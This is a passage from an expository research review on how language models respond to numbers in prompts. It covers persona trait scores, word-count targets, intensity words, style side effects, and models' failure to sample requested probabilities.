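Results varied widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. Numeric prompts hardly changed how tense (slope 0.10), unstable (0.09) or angry (0.17) the text was, perhaps because chatbots' training discourages such writing. Adjusting the probabilities raised those slopes to between 0.81 and 0.99, but it did worse than the numeric prompt on friendly (0.10 against 0.34) and generous (−0.08 against 0.31). This may be because a chatbot is already friendly, so the instruction barely changes its token probabilities and leaves little to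 scale up.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, and some of their choices favour it. They spread $\lambda$ from −10 to 10 over the seven levels, so at level 1 the software pushed hard against the attribute. They also found that the effect stopped growing at about $\lambda=3.3$, or level 5. Levels 5, 6 and 7 should therefore read much alike, so the steps are uneven even though the slope is steeper. The slider in their finished system covers only $\lambda$ from 0 to 3, which is less than the gap between two adjacent levels in the test, so the published slopes don't describe what its users get.

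The baseline prompt also gave little more than a number, with no description of what a 2 or a 7 should look like. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompting with a method that changes the model's internal state, prompting did about as well or better. The two studies used different models and methods, but they also used different kinds of prompts. Zhou and colleagues tuned their phrases for each model, while Zhang and colleagues did not tell Qwen3-8B what the number meant.

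### Personality scores

Personality seems to have a ready-made measure in the standard questionnaires psychologists use to score five broad traits, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) wrote a score for each trait into the prompt. They raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10, kept the other four at 50, and had three open models fill in two questionnaires. Their "simple" prompt described each trait in general terms, their "specific" prompt described its finer facets, and a third combined the two.

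Of the 90 correlations between assigned and measured traits, 74 were above 0.85. LLaMA3-8B accounted for 12 of the 16 lower ones. Under the simple prompt, its correlation for openness was 0.486 on one questionnaire and −0.235 on the other, and neither differs significantly from zero.

A correlation above 0.85 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Neither ordinary correlation nor Spearman's measures the slope, so a model whose answers change very little across the scale can still score 1. A model that gave one fixed set of answers for every value below 50 and another for every value from 50 up would get 0.87, and one with three fixed sets (low, middle and high) would get 0.94. Phi4-14B exceeded 0.94 in seven of its ten results under the simple prompt, which suggests a finer response than three fixed sets, but many of the other correlations don't suggest one.

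Cho and Cheong also tested whether the amounts were right. They wrote the trait scores of each of 17 graduate students into a prompt and had the model answer the same questionnaire the student had answered. The root-mean-square error was about 1.8, compared with about 2.0 for random traits. A model can evidently get the order right when one trait changes and still be almost no better than chance at reproducing a whole profile.

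### Whether a questionnaire measures conduct

A more basic objection is that the model can answer these tests by converting one number into another. The prompt gives the model's extraversion as 80 out of 100 and describes extraverts as outgoing. The model then rates, from 1 to 5, how far it agrees that it is outgoing. It can answer 4 without any change in how it talks to people. Psychologists accept a person's answers because studies have linked such answers to what people do, but those studies don't show that the link holds for a language model with a score in its prompt.

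A model that does the conversion well has still kept the order of the numbers and perhaps their size, and LLaMA3-8B's results for openness show that not every model manages this. Questionnaires are therefore useful for finding models that fail, but researchers have to look at other behaviour to learn whether the number affects anything else.

In the same study, Cho and Cheong gave pairs of agents random trait scores and had each pair talk for 20 turns. Three LLM judges then said which agent showed more of a trait, or that the two were similar. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the judges were right 35% to 47% of the time. A follow-up, *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), used topics that bring out a given trait, such as a disagreement with a friend for agreeableness. It also dropped the "similar" option, so guessing would be right half the time. With scores in the prompt,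 judges picked the right agent in 64% of cases for Llama-3-8B, 65% for Gemma-2-9B and 51% for OLMo-2-13B. Human raters were right 73% of the time on Llama's dialogues. Since the scores were random, some pairs must have been nearly equal, so even a model that followed the numbers perfectly would fall short of 100%.

*FATE-5* also tests the objection more directly. Cho and colleagues trained a small network to turn the five scores into extra input for the model, partly by rewarding questionnaire answers that matched the scores. On two questionnaires not used in training, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.99 and the typical error was 9 to 12 points out of 100, far better than the other methods they tried. In dialogue, the judges identified the right agent 73% to 76% of the time. Steering vectors, which add a fixed direction to the model's internal state and involve no questionnaire training, reached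 74% to 80%. The trained network was therefore no better than steering in dialogue, despite its large lead on questionnaires. However, the steered agents talked very unnaturally, and exaggerated traits may be easier to recognise.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested decisions rather than conversation. They gave 12 models a persona, described in words, that was either agreeable or self-controlled. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which turning over more cards increases both the reward and the risk.

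They then tried to infer from a model's scores whether it had been given the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had been given the agreeable persona by about 37 to 81, depending on how they had worded the persona. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Risk-taking scores were no better for identifying the self-controlled persona.

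This is the best evidence for the objection, but it has two weaknesses. Han and colleagues chose sycophancy and risk-taking because these had already shown odd relations to the models' self-reports, so other behaviour might have changed more. It also isn't obvious that an agreeable character should give up a moral view when a stranger disagrees. Agreeable people tend to do so, but a model could follow the instruction by being kind while keeping its answer.

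Other evidence shows that trait instructions do change how a model talks. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, told GPT-5.2 to be high in one trait and had another model rate its side of a conversation. The instruction accounted for about 93% of the variation in rated neuroticism. For openness it accounted for only 25%, while the agent's role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) accounted for 42%. They compared "high" with no instruction, so their results can't show whether the model would behave differently when told 60 rather than 80.

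Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring a response curve for personality in free text. Their attributes included forgiving (slope 0.23) and agreeable (0.32), as well as tense. Those slopes suggest that numbers do affect how small open models write, but much less than one would expect from the questionnaire correlations.

### Emotions as coordinates

Psychologists also place emotions on numeric axes. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, arousal is how much energy it has, and dominance is how much control the person feels. Some researchers put these values in prompts. *AI with Emotions* (2025), for example, asked models to play a character with given arousal and valence values between −1 and 1, then used a sentiment classifier to place the replies on the same two axes.

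Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, tested whether numbers are a good way to ask a model for an emotion. They had GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 write sentences for 18 emotions, each specified in four forms: a word such as "anxious", an emoji, three numbers from −5 to +5 (one per axis), or the same three axes rated in words from "very low" to "very high". Participants saw the emotion in one of these forms and chose the best fit from four sentences, one written from each form. Random choices would match the form 25% of the time. People who saw the emotion word chose the sentence written from it 62% of the time for GPT-4 and 58% for LLaMA-3. The rates for the verbal scale were 52% and 31%, and the numbers did very poorly.

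The verbal scale worked better than the numbers it replaced, even though it has only five steps per axis and so carries less information. That would make sense if the models treated the numbers as rough labels and gained nothing from the extra precision. But the participants also had to interpret the numbers, and someone who can't picture valence −4, arousal +1 and dominance −2.5 can't tell which sentence fits. Choudhury and colleagues raise this possibility, and their design can't separate the models' difficulty with the numbers from the participants'.

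A newer model can translate a number into words by itself. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write system prompts for assistants with set trait levels, such as empathy at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. The levels that people assigned agreed closely with the model's, with an $R^2$ of 0.88, meaning that a straight line accounts for 88% of the variation. This check measured how well the model had turned levels into instructions, so an assistant that follows those instructions might still not behave in ten distinct ways.

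### Giving the number a unit

Another solution is to choose a measuring instrument and define the scale by its readings. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a method that changes a model's internal state by an adjustable strength, a setting with no meaning of its own. For each trait, they tried several strengths on ten questions, had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100, and fitted a curve on which the score never falls as strength increases. To get a score of 60, the software uses the strength at which the curve reaches 60.

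With sycophancy requested at 20, 40, 60 and 80, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 13, 37, 56 and 81 on ten new questions. Across seven traits and three models, scores missed the requested value by an average of 4.7 to 6.2 points. Each trait and each version of a model needs its own lookup from score to strength. In one version of Qwen, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for "evil" and 0.61 for "hallucinating". For sycophancy, it required 1.49 before Jin and colleagues trained the model further and 0.87 afterwards.

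The model isn't given the requested score in this set-up, but the same correction would work for numbers in a prompt, just as a user can get 300 words from the invented Model A by asking for 430. Calibration can make the steps even, but it can't extend the range. Jin and colleagues could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 targets they set for each model, and they left the rest out of the average miss. Numeric prompts moved Qwen3-8B's ratings by about two points out of a possible six. Calibration could spread a user's seven levels evenly over those two points, but a user who asked for the most formal letter would still get one that the judge rates well below 7.

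## Whether a number keeps its meaning when the prompt changes

Calibrating a request, such as by asking for 430 words to get 300, works only if the response curve stays the same when the rest of the prompt changes.

A number that works as a quantity therefore needs two more properties. First, it should mean the same thing when the instruction is reworded. "Use exactly 300 words" and "the word count should be exactly 300" are the same request. On most readings, 6 out of 10 and 60 out of 100 are also equivalent, so changing the scale is a useful check. Second, changing the number should change only the property it specifies. Raising formality from 3 to 6 shouldn't make a letter twice as long.

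The second property can't hold perfectly, because some attributes are correlated in ordinary English. Formal letters tend to use longer words, so they are usually a little harder to read.

### One word count in many wordings

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues tested the first property with a suite named WISE. It has 100 short tasks, such as stating which planet is the largest, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They put the same target into different sentences, ran each prompt three times on up to 13 models, and had a program count every word in the visible reply. Nine of the models received these four wordings, where N is the target:

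| Wording | Exact compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% |

Negation, which language models often handle poorly, can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording is affirmative and did almost as badly as the fourth. Zhan and colleagues point to a combination of sentence length, the number's position, and negation.

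The phrase around the number may matter too. Eleven models received ten wordings in all, and their scores fall into three groups that don't overlap:

| What the sentence contains (for a target of 8) | Number of wordings | Exact compliance |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly 8 words" | 3 | 47% to 50% |
| "8 words", without "exactly" | 4 | 34% to 41% |
| "8", with "words" or "word count" elsewhere | 3 | 19% to 29% |

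Even the awkward "Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words" scored 50%, slightly above the plain wording. If the phrase is what matters, the models respond partly to familiar wording and not just to the number. But this grouping was made after the results were known, the wordings differ in other ways, and at least one model doesn't fit it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% on "Avoid using any number of words other than N" and only 36% on the affirmative sentence that ends with the number.

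The rate of exact compliance also understates how much the models respond to the number. With the plain wording, the eleven models hit the target 49.5% of the time, but their average error was only 0.71 words, so a typical miss was off by one or two words. Since the targets are two or three words apart, the average reply lengths were almost certainly in the right order. The "avoid" wording raised the average error to 2.96 words, or about four words per miss. With "Use no word count except N", 9% of replies had at most two words. The number seems to have had no effect in cases like GPT-5.5's answer of "Au" to a request for a five-word reply about the symbol for gold.

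Five people found the odd wordings clear. Asked whether each of six wordings required exactly N words, they said yes at least 90% of the time for every one. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but that wording still lowered the models' compliance by 12 points.

The wording can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 came first of the eleven models with the plain wording, at 81%. With "Use no word count except N", it fell to 24% and fifth place, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 42%. About a quarter of the pairs of models swapped order. A benchmark that uses one fixed wording therefore partly measures how well each model handles that wording.

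Zhan and colleagues found smaller effects when the target was looser. For a reply of 8 to 12 words, "avoid" wording lowered compliance from 89% to 81% across six models. For using a given keyword exactly once, it lowered compliance from 77% to 44%. On a test of strict data formatting, "avoid" wording raised the average from 13% to 21%, but nearly all of the gain came from one model, GPT-4o mini.

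These results apply to very short replies, since no exact target was above 12 words. The researchers also turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it couldn't draft a reply and count the words before answering. A model that does this might be much less sensitive to wording. The researchers left two Gemini models out of the main results. As the target rose from 5 to 12 words, the average length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's saved replies fell from 3.7 words to 2.9. The software may have saved only part of each reply, so these averages may not mean that the model ignored the target.

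### Small changes to the number

Another test is to change the number slightly and check whether the model still follows the instruction. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, gave Qwen3-8B word limits from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts, even though any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. These failures don't necessarily mean that the model misread 610, because it writes a new text for each prompt, and a small change in the prompt can lead to a very different text.

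The researchers then took 541 prompts from IFEval, a standard set of instructions that a program can check, and wrote nine variants of each. Three rephrased the prompt, three added an instruction, and three changed a number or the task. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of the 541 prompts.

That fall is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than it seems. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random, whatever their wording, would pass all ten in a set only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better, so its failures must cluster in certain sets, presumably the hard ones. Changing a number or the task did about as little harm as rephrasing. GPT-5 passed the original and three such variants in 88.7% of sets, compared with 90.4% for the original and three rephrasings.

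*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models did worse at arithmetic when the numerals were in a less common script or format. Including a few numeric examples in the prompt helped a lot, but an explicit hint made no noticeable difference.

### Turning "slightly" into a number

People often describe an amount in words, as in "slightly increase the budget", so a model that carries out the request has to choose a number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) studied how Claude Haiku 4.5 makes this choice. This is the same model whose exact compliance in WISE fell from 55% to 5% with the first "avoid" wording. In Tabach's simulated workplace, employees divide their time among three tasks, and the model sets the percentages through a software tool.

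Tabach told the model that architects should spend "slightly more time on innovation", then replaced "slightly" with nine other words, running each prompt 30 times. The ten words produced only five different median allocations:

| Intensity words | Median share of time for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly, drastically, dramatically | 60%, 65% or 70% |

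The Spearman correlation with the intended order of strength was 0.845. Tabach chose that order himself and has not yet compared it with people's judgments, so the model may be merging words that people also treat as equivalent. He also didn't test "more" alone, so the 50% could just be what the model picks for any increase.

When asked for an exact percentage, the model set it correctly every time, but there were only 20 such runs, and the model only had to copy the number into the tool. Writing exactly eight words is harder because the model has to produce the amount instead of repeating the numeral. The same model can therefore follow numbers perfectly in one setting and poorly in another. For a user who controls a tool and has a definite amount in mind, giving the number is clearly safer than choosing between "slightly" and "somewhat".

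### Whether the starting point should matter

In most of his runs, Tabach also told the model the current allocation, which ranged from 0% to 89%. The current allocation accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranks of the results, and the intensity word for only 8%. He concludes that the current state largely determines what the model does and that an intensity word has no fixed numeric meaning.

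The comparison doesn't establish that by itself, because an allocation that is increased has to end above where it started. Suppose a model always added 2 points for the weakest word, 4 for the next, and so on up to 20 for the strongest. Each word would have a fixed meaning, but with Tabach's starting allocations from 0% to 75%, the starting point would still account for over 90% of the variance in the final allocations.

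The gap between strong and weak words shrank as innovation's starting allocation rose. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, strong words such as "drastically" led to allocations about 40 points higher than weak words such as "slightly" did. At 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% there was none, because all ten words gave 80%. Some shrinkage makes sense, since a higher start leaves less room for an increase. But if each word meant a fixed share of the remaining room, a 40-point gap at 0% would become 20 points at 50% and 10 points at 75%, much larger than the gaps observed.

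At 89%, the model often made no change at all. It never acted on "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", and usually explained that the three shares must add up to 100%. One can defend this, because a significant increase from 89% may be impossible. It is harder to defend the difference between two near-synonyms: the model made no change in 29 of 30 runs for "dramatically" but in only 2 of 30 for "drastically", where it usually went close to the maximum. (Wording can also affect whether a model answers a question or abstains, which matters for confidence thresholds.)

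"Slightly more" is a comparison, so its effect can reasonably depend on the starting point. The error is that stronger wording stops producing larger increases even when the scale has room for them. But an exact target, such as "set innovation to 40%", should give 40% from any starting point. "Increase innovation by 20%" is ambiguous even though it contains a number, because from 50% it could mean 60% or 70%.

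An irrelevant number in the prompt can shift a language model's numerical judgment, an error called anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced this effect inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If anchoring also occurs in Tabach's experiment, part of the dependence on the starting allocation is a mistake, but his design can't separate that part from sensible use of the information. Adding an unrelated percentage to the prompt would be a simple way to test for anchoring.

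### Measuring side effects

Testing the second property, that a number changes only what it names, requires measuring more than one attribute at once. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) did this for rewriting in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas instead of an LLM judge. A text's four scores form a vector, or a point in space, and a request to rewrite the text is an arrow from that point to another.

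Let $\mathbf z_0$ be the original text, $\mathbf z^*$ the text the user wants and $\hat{\mathbf z}$ the text the model writes. The *steering error* is the distance from the result to the target, $\lVert\mathbf z^*-\hat{\mathbf z}\rVert$. Chang and colleagues split the error $\mathbf e=\mathbf z^*-\hat{\mathbf z}$ into a part along the requested direction, $\mathbf e_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $\mathbf e_{\perp}$:

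$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf e_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf z^*-\mathbf z_0\rVert}\qquad\qquad\text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf e_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf z}-\mathbf z_0\rVert}$$

*Miscalibration* is how far the model undershoots or overshoots the change the user wanted, as a share of that change. *Orthogonality* measures side effects. It is how far the model moves in directions the user didn't ask for, as a share of the total change it made.

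Take a text with reading difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4. The user wants difficulty 0.7 and the same formality, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). It fell 0.1 short on difficulty and added 0.3 of formality that nobody wanted:

$$\text{steering error}=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}\approx0.32$$

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.25\qquad\qquad\text{side effects}=\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}}\approx0.71$$

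Measuring only reading difficulty would show that the model delivered three quarters of the change, which sounds good, but would miss an equally large change in formality.

The side-effect measure is also the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, which is 45 degrees in this example. In the main test, Chang and colleagues made 2,048 requests to models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median side-effect score, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees if the text moved in roughly the right direction. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved with size.

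But these side effects include uneven changes to the attributes the user asked for, as well as changes to those the user left out. The main results mix the two, because each request in the main test named three of the four attributes. Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more formality and 0.4 more length, and the model adds only the length. No other attribute has changed, but the measure is again 0.71 because the combined change is in the wrong direction.

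Chang and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read without mentioning formality, and formality tended to rise too. The model made larger errors when asked to move the two in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal (median steering error 0.54), than when asked to move them in the same direction (0.40).

This might be a reasonable reading of English, much like taking the starting allocation into account. Difficult texts are usually more formal, so a user who asks for either quality may expect both. That reasoning doesn't apply when a user explicitly asks for a formal text that is easy to read. Such a text is possible because the difficulty formula depends on sentence length and syllables per word, whereas the formality formula depends on the mix of parts of speech. For example, short sentences with many nouns can score as both formal and easy to read.

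Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to change anything else left large side effects. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, with the steering error as a penalty, helped with the amount of change. The averages below are for requests to change one of two attributes:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
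| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model scored low for side effects partly because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model stopped copying texts and made much larger changes, and about the same share of its changes were side effects.

None of the main requests contained a number. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes, "much" for large ones and no modifier for those in between. The researchers grouped the scores to match, so a model didn't have to infer exactly what "slightly" meant. They also tried a 1-to-10 scale with Llama 3.1 8B, but it improved the results only a little.

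### Two numbers in one prompt

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that asked for texts at a numbered level, such as humour at level 2/4, and explained that 0 meant none and 4 meant the maximum. GPT-4.1 compared the five resulting texts in pairs, and the researchers correlated its ranking with the levels requested. They then added a second attribute to the prompt, with its own level set at random.

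Adding a persuasiveness level to the prompt lowered the average Spearman correlation for humour in short stories from 0.81 to 0.33 for Llama 3.2 11B and from 0.95 to 0.74 for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 0.92 to 0.88 for Qwen3-14B. Llama's correlation was still only 0.36 when persuasiveness stayed at one level while humour varied, so the second number doesn't have to vary to interfere with the first.

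Some attributes were hard to control even when the prompt specified no others. When Llama wrote arguments, its correlation for clarity was −0.02, so the requested number had no consistent effect on how the arguments ranked in clarity. Perhaps a chatbot writes about as clearly as it can by default and rarely needs to write unclearly.

The correlation can fall even if the model still follows the order of the numbers. If adding a second number reduces the effect of the first, the five texts become more alike, and random variation in the writing or judging can more easily put them in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues' slopes for Qwen3-8B support this explanation, since they also fell as the prompt set more attributes. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may do better.

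Style words have side effects even without numbers. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly, professional or curious, and had a judge compare each reply with a neutral one of similar length. In 59% of the pairs of different styles, asking for one style moved the judge's preference on the other at least 10 points away from an even split. Many of these shifts are harmless. A friendly reply, for example, should also seem more caring. Others could be a nuisance, such as in everyday conversation, where "friendly" made six of the eight models seem less professional.

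A word's effect can also depend on its place in the sentence. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt changed models' scores on a multiple-choice exam. Whether an influential adjective raised or lowered the score depended on its grammatical role and position, and the effects were largely different in unrelated models.

A number attached to a style word probably has these effects too. If "friendly" makes a reply less professional, then raising friendliness from 3 to 6 may lower professionalism further, and a user who wants to keep the reply professional would have to set a second number. Cho, Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to correct such shifts, including extra instructions and further training. These often moved the affected style in the right direction but commonly weakened the style the user had asked for.

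## Requested frequencies: say "1" 49% of the time

A program can count the words in one reply, and a judge can rate one letter for formality, but a frequency takes many replies to check. If a prompt asks for "1" with probability 49% and "0" otherwise, it allows both answers, so no single reply can satisfy the request or break it. Only a long run can, and even a perfect source would rarely hit the number exactly. A source that gives "1" with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tries produces $np$ ones on average, with a standard deviation of

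$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

If a model says "1" with a probability of 45%, 100 tries should give 45 ones, give or take about 5, so a count of 38 or 52 would not be unusual. An experimenter would need about 20,000 tries at each value to tell a true 49% from a true 50%.

An experimenter can collect such a run in two ways. One is to send the same prompt many times in independent calls. The model can't see its earlier answers, so it can't make up for a string of zeros, and the probability has to be right within each call. The other is to ask for many choices in one reply, where the model can read its earlier choices and adjust the later ones. A model could then write 49 ones and 51 zeros by keeping count, without choosing at random.

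### A step at 50%

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, first tested independent calls. Their prompt gave the probabilities of both "1" and "0", and they made 100 calls at each requested probability. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it gave "1" in 2% of calls, which is 8.6 standard deviations too low. A source that produced "1" with 45% probability would have less than a 1 in 10²² chance of giving two or fewer ones in 100 calls.

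Gemini almost never answered "1" when asked to do so less than 50% of the time, and almost always did when asked to do so more than 50% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest setting available, made almost no difference. Seven other models had the same step-shaped response curve.

These models read the number accurately, since they gave opposite answers for 49% and 51% instead of treating both as "about half". A one-point difference also overrode strong habits. Gemini chose "sun" 98% of the time when "sun" and "moon" were each set at 50%, but never when "sun" was set at 49%. However, the output depended only on which side of 50% the number was on.

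Requests with three options gave less consistent results. Yang and Zhang fixed "1" at 40% and divided the rest between "0" and "2". When they assigned 50% to "0", making it the most probable option, the rates at which five models answered "0" ranged from 0% to 100%. The rule "always pick the most probable option" therefore describes the two-option results well, but not all of the three-option results.

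### Ten choices in one reply

To measure how far a curve is from the request, Yang and Zhang defined *step-similarity*, $S$. With $r(p)$ for the observed frequency of "1" when the prompt asks for $p$,

$$S=4\int_0^1 |r(p)-p|\,dp$$

A perfect response scores 0 and a perfect step scores 1. The score's name is a little misleading, because a model that ignored the request and answered "1" half the time would also score 1. Chance also adds to the score, so with 100 calls per value, even a true random source would score about 0.13.

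When Yang and Zhang asked for two choices in one reply, the first was still a step function of the requested percentage, with $S$ at 0.958. The second mostly corrected the first. At a requested 49%, the models wrote "0" and then usually "1", and just above 50% they wrote "1" and then usually "0". Averaging over all the choices in a reply brought Gemini much closer to the request, but a model could achieve most of this improvement without any randomness. If it always wrote the number of ones nearest to the request, it would be off by a quarter of a choice on average, which makes $S$ equal to $1/D$ for $D$ choices.

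| Choices per reply | $S$ of Gemini 2.5 Pro's average | $S$ from rounding to the nearest count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.10 |

The totals also varied too little from reply to reply. If a model chose "1" with a probability of 15% each time, about 20% of its ten-choice replies would contain no ones and 18% would contain three or more. Most of the models wrote exactly one "1" in nearly every reply, and Qwen 3 wrote none in 98.8% of replies.

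Even the tenth choice, taken alone, was far from the requested frequency. Picking one of the ten at random would work better, since its frequency would equal the average of all ten. But the software would need a random number generator to pick it, and that generator could make the original choice directly.

### The 2026 studies

Later studies tested more models and more kinds of request. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw from 15 standard probability distributions. When the values came from 1,000 independent calls, ten of the models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When the models wrote 1,000 values in one reply, the median model passed 7% of the distributions and the best passed 40%. For one distribution, the models had to answer "1" with probability 70%. In independent calls,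 seven of the 11 missed this target by about 30 points, the same error a model would make by always answering "1".

The same failure appears in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues told six models to spread the correct answers of multiple-choice questions evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A. In another test, the models had to describe people in coats, with each of seven colours equally likely. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

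Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found similar failures in the Gemini and Qwen3 families. In their example of the harm this can cause, a model guards four servers, inspects one per call, and is prompted to choose each with equal probability. If it does, an attack on any server succeeds 75% of the time. Three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who noticed and targeted it would succeed 97% to 99.9% of the time.

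The step is sharper in some models than in others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) worked mainly with GPT-4o, which gave its preferred answer in all 200 calls when asked for a 70/30 split. They then tested five other models, again with 200 calls per request. The table gives the share of calls that returned the model's most frequent answer. If a model followed the request, this share would be close to the first number in the row.

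| Requested split (%) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 77% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 83% |
| 50/50 | 65% | 95% | 78% | 79% | 95% |
| 50/30/20 | 95% | 100% | 66% | 72% | 99% |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | 50% | 100% | 61% | 87% | 99% |

GPT-5.4 came fairly close on three of the four requests and was far off on the fourth. However, a model can match a single requested percentage by accident. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, came within 2 points of a 70/30 split but was off by 41 when asked to simulate a fair coin. To find out whether GPT-5.4's output frequency rises gradually with the requested percentage or switches fairly abruptly, someone would have to vary the percentage in small steps, as Yang and Zhang did.

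*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test, with 448 problems. Some name a distribution, and others describe a random process in words or code. The model answers each problem 100 times in independent calls. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. The score, KS@100, is the share of problems on which the test does not reject the model's answers.

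The test is lenient: a model fails a problem only when the p-value is below 0.0001. On a two-option problem, a model could miss the requested frequency by about 22 points and still pass. Even so, the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed only 32.6% of the problems. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, the newer GPT-5.4 15.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. These scores are with reasoning turned off. Turning it on added at most about 3.5 points for the four models Abaskohi and colleagues tried.

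Newer models don't do reliably better in these results. The most recent models in the four studies are from the generation of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for later models.

### Why one answer wins

Yang and Zhang suspect training on problems with one correct answer. A little algebra shows why this would put the step at exactly 50%. Suppose training treats each reply as a guess about an outcome that is "1" with probability $p$, and rewards a correct guess with one point. A model that answers "1" with probability $r$ earns on average

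$$rp+(1-r)(1-p)=(1-p)+r(2p-1)$$

If $p$ is below 50%, the last term is negative and the best choice is $r=0$. If $p$ is above 50%, the best choice is $r=1$. At 49%, always answering "0" earns 0.51 points per call, whereas following the request earns 0.5002. The advantage is small, but no mix of answers scores higher than this rule. A model trained this way would learn to always give whichever answer was requested more often.

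GPT-4o's token probabilities, measured by Jang and colleagues, suggest that the model treated a requested frequency as a reason to choose the favoured option. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two answers, in nats. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 nats. When the prompt offered options A and B without frequencies, A led by 6.5 nats, or odds of about 665 to 1. Asking for A 70% of the time and B 30% widened the gap to 14.75 nats, or about 2.5 million to 1. Reversing the percentages made the model answer B every time.

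Raising the temperature couldn't fix GPT-4o's answers, because temperature divides the gap, and shrinking the gap from 14.75 nats to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17. At the maximum of 2, the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1. Raising the temperature can help when the gap is smaller. Nemotron 3 Super's pass rate on UnpredictaBench's text and code problems rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to 40% at 1.2.

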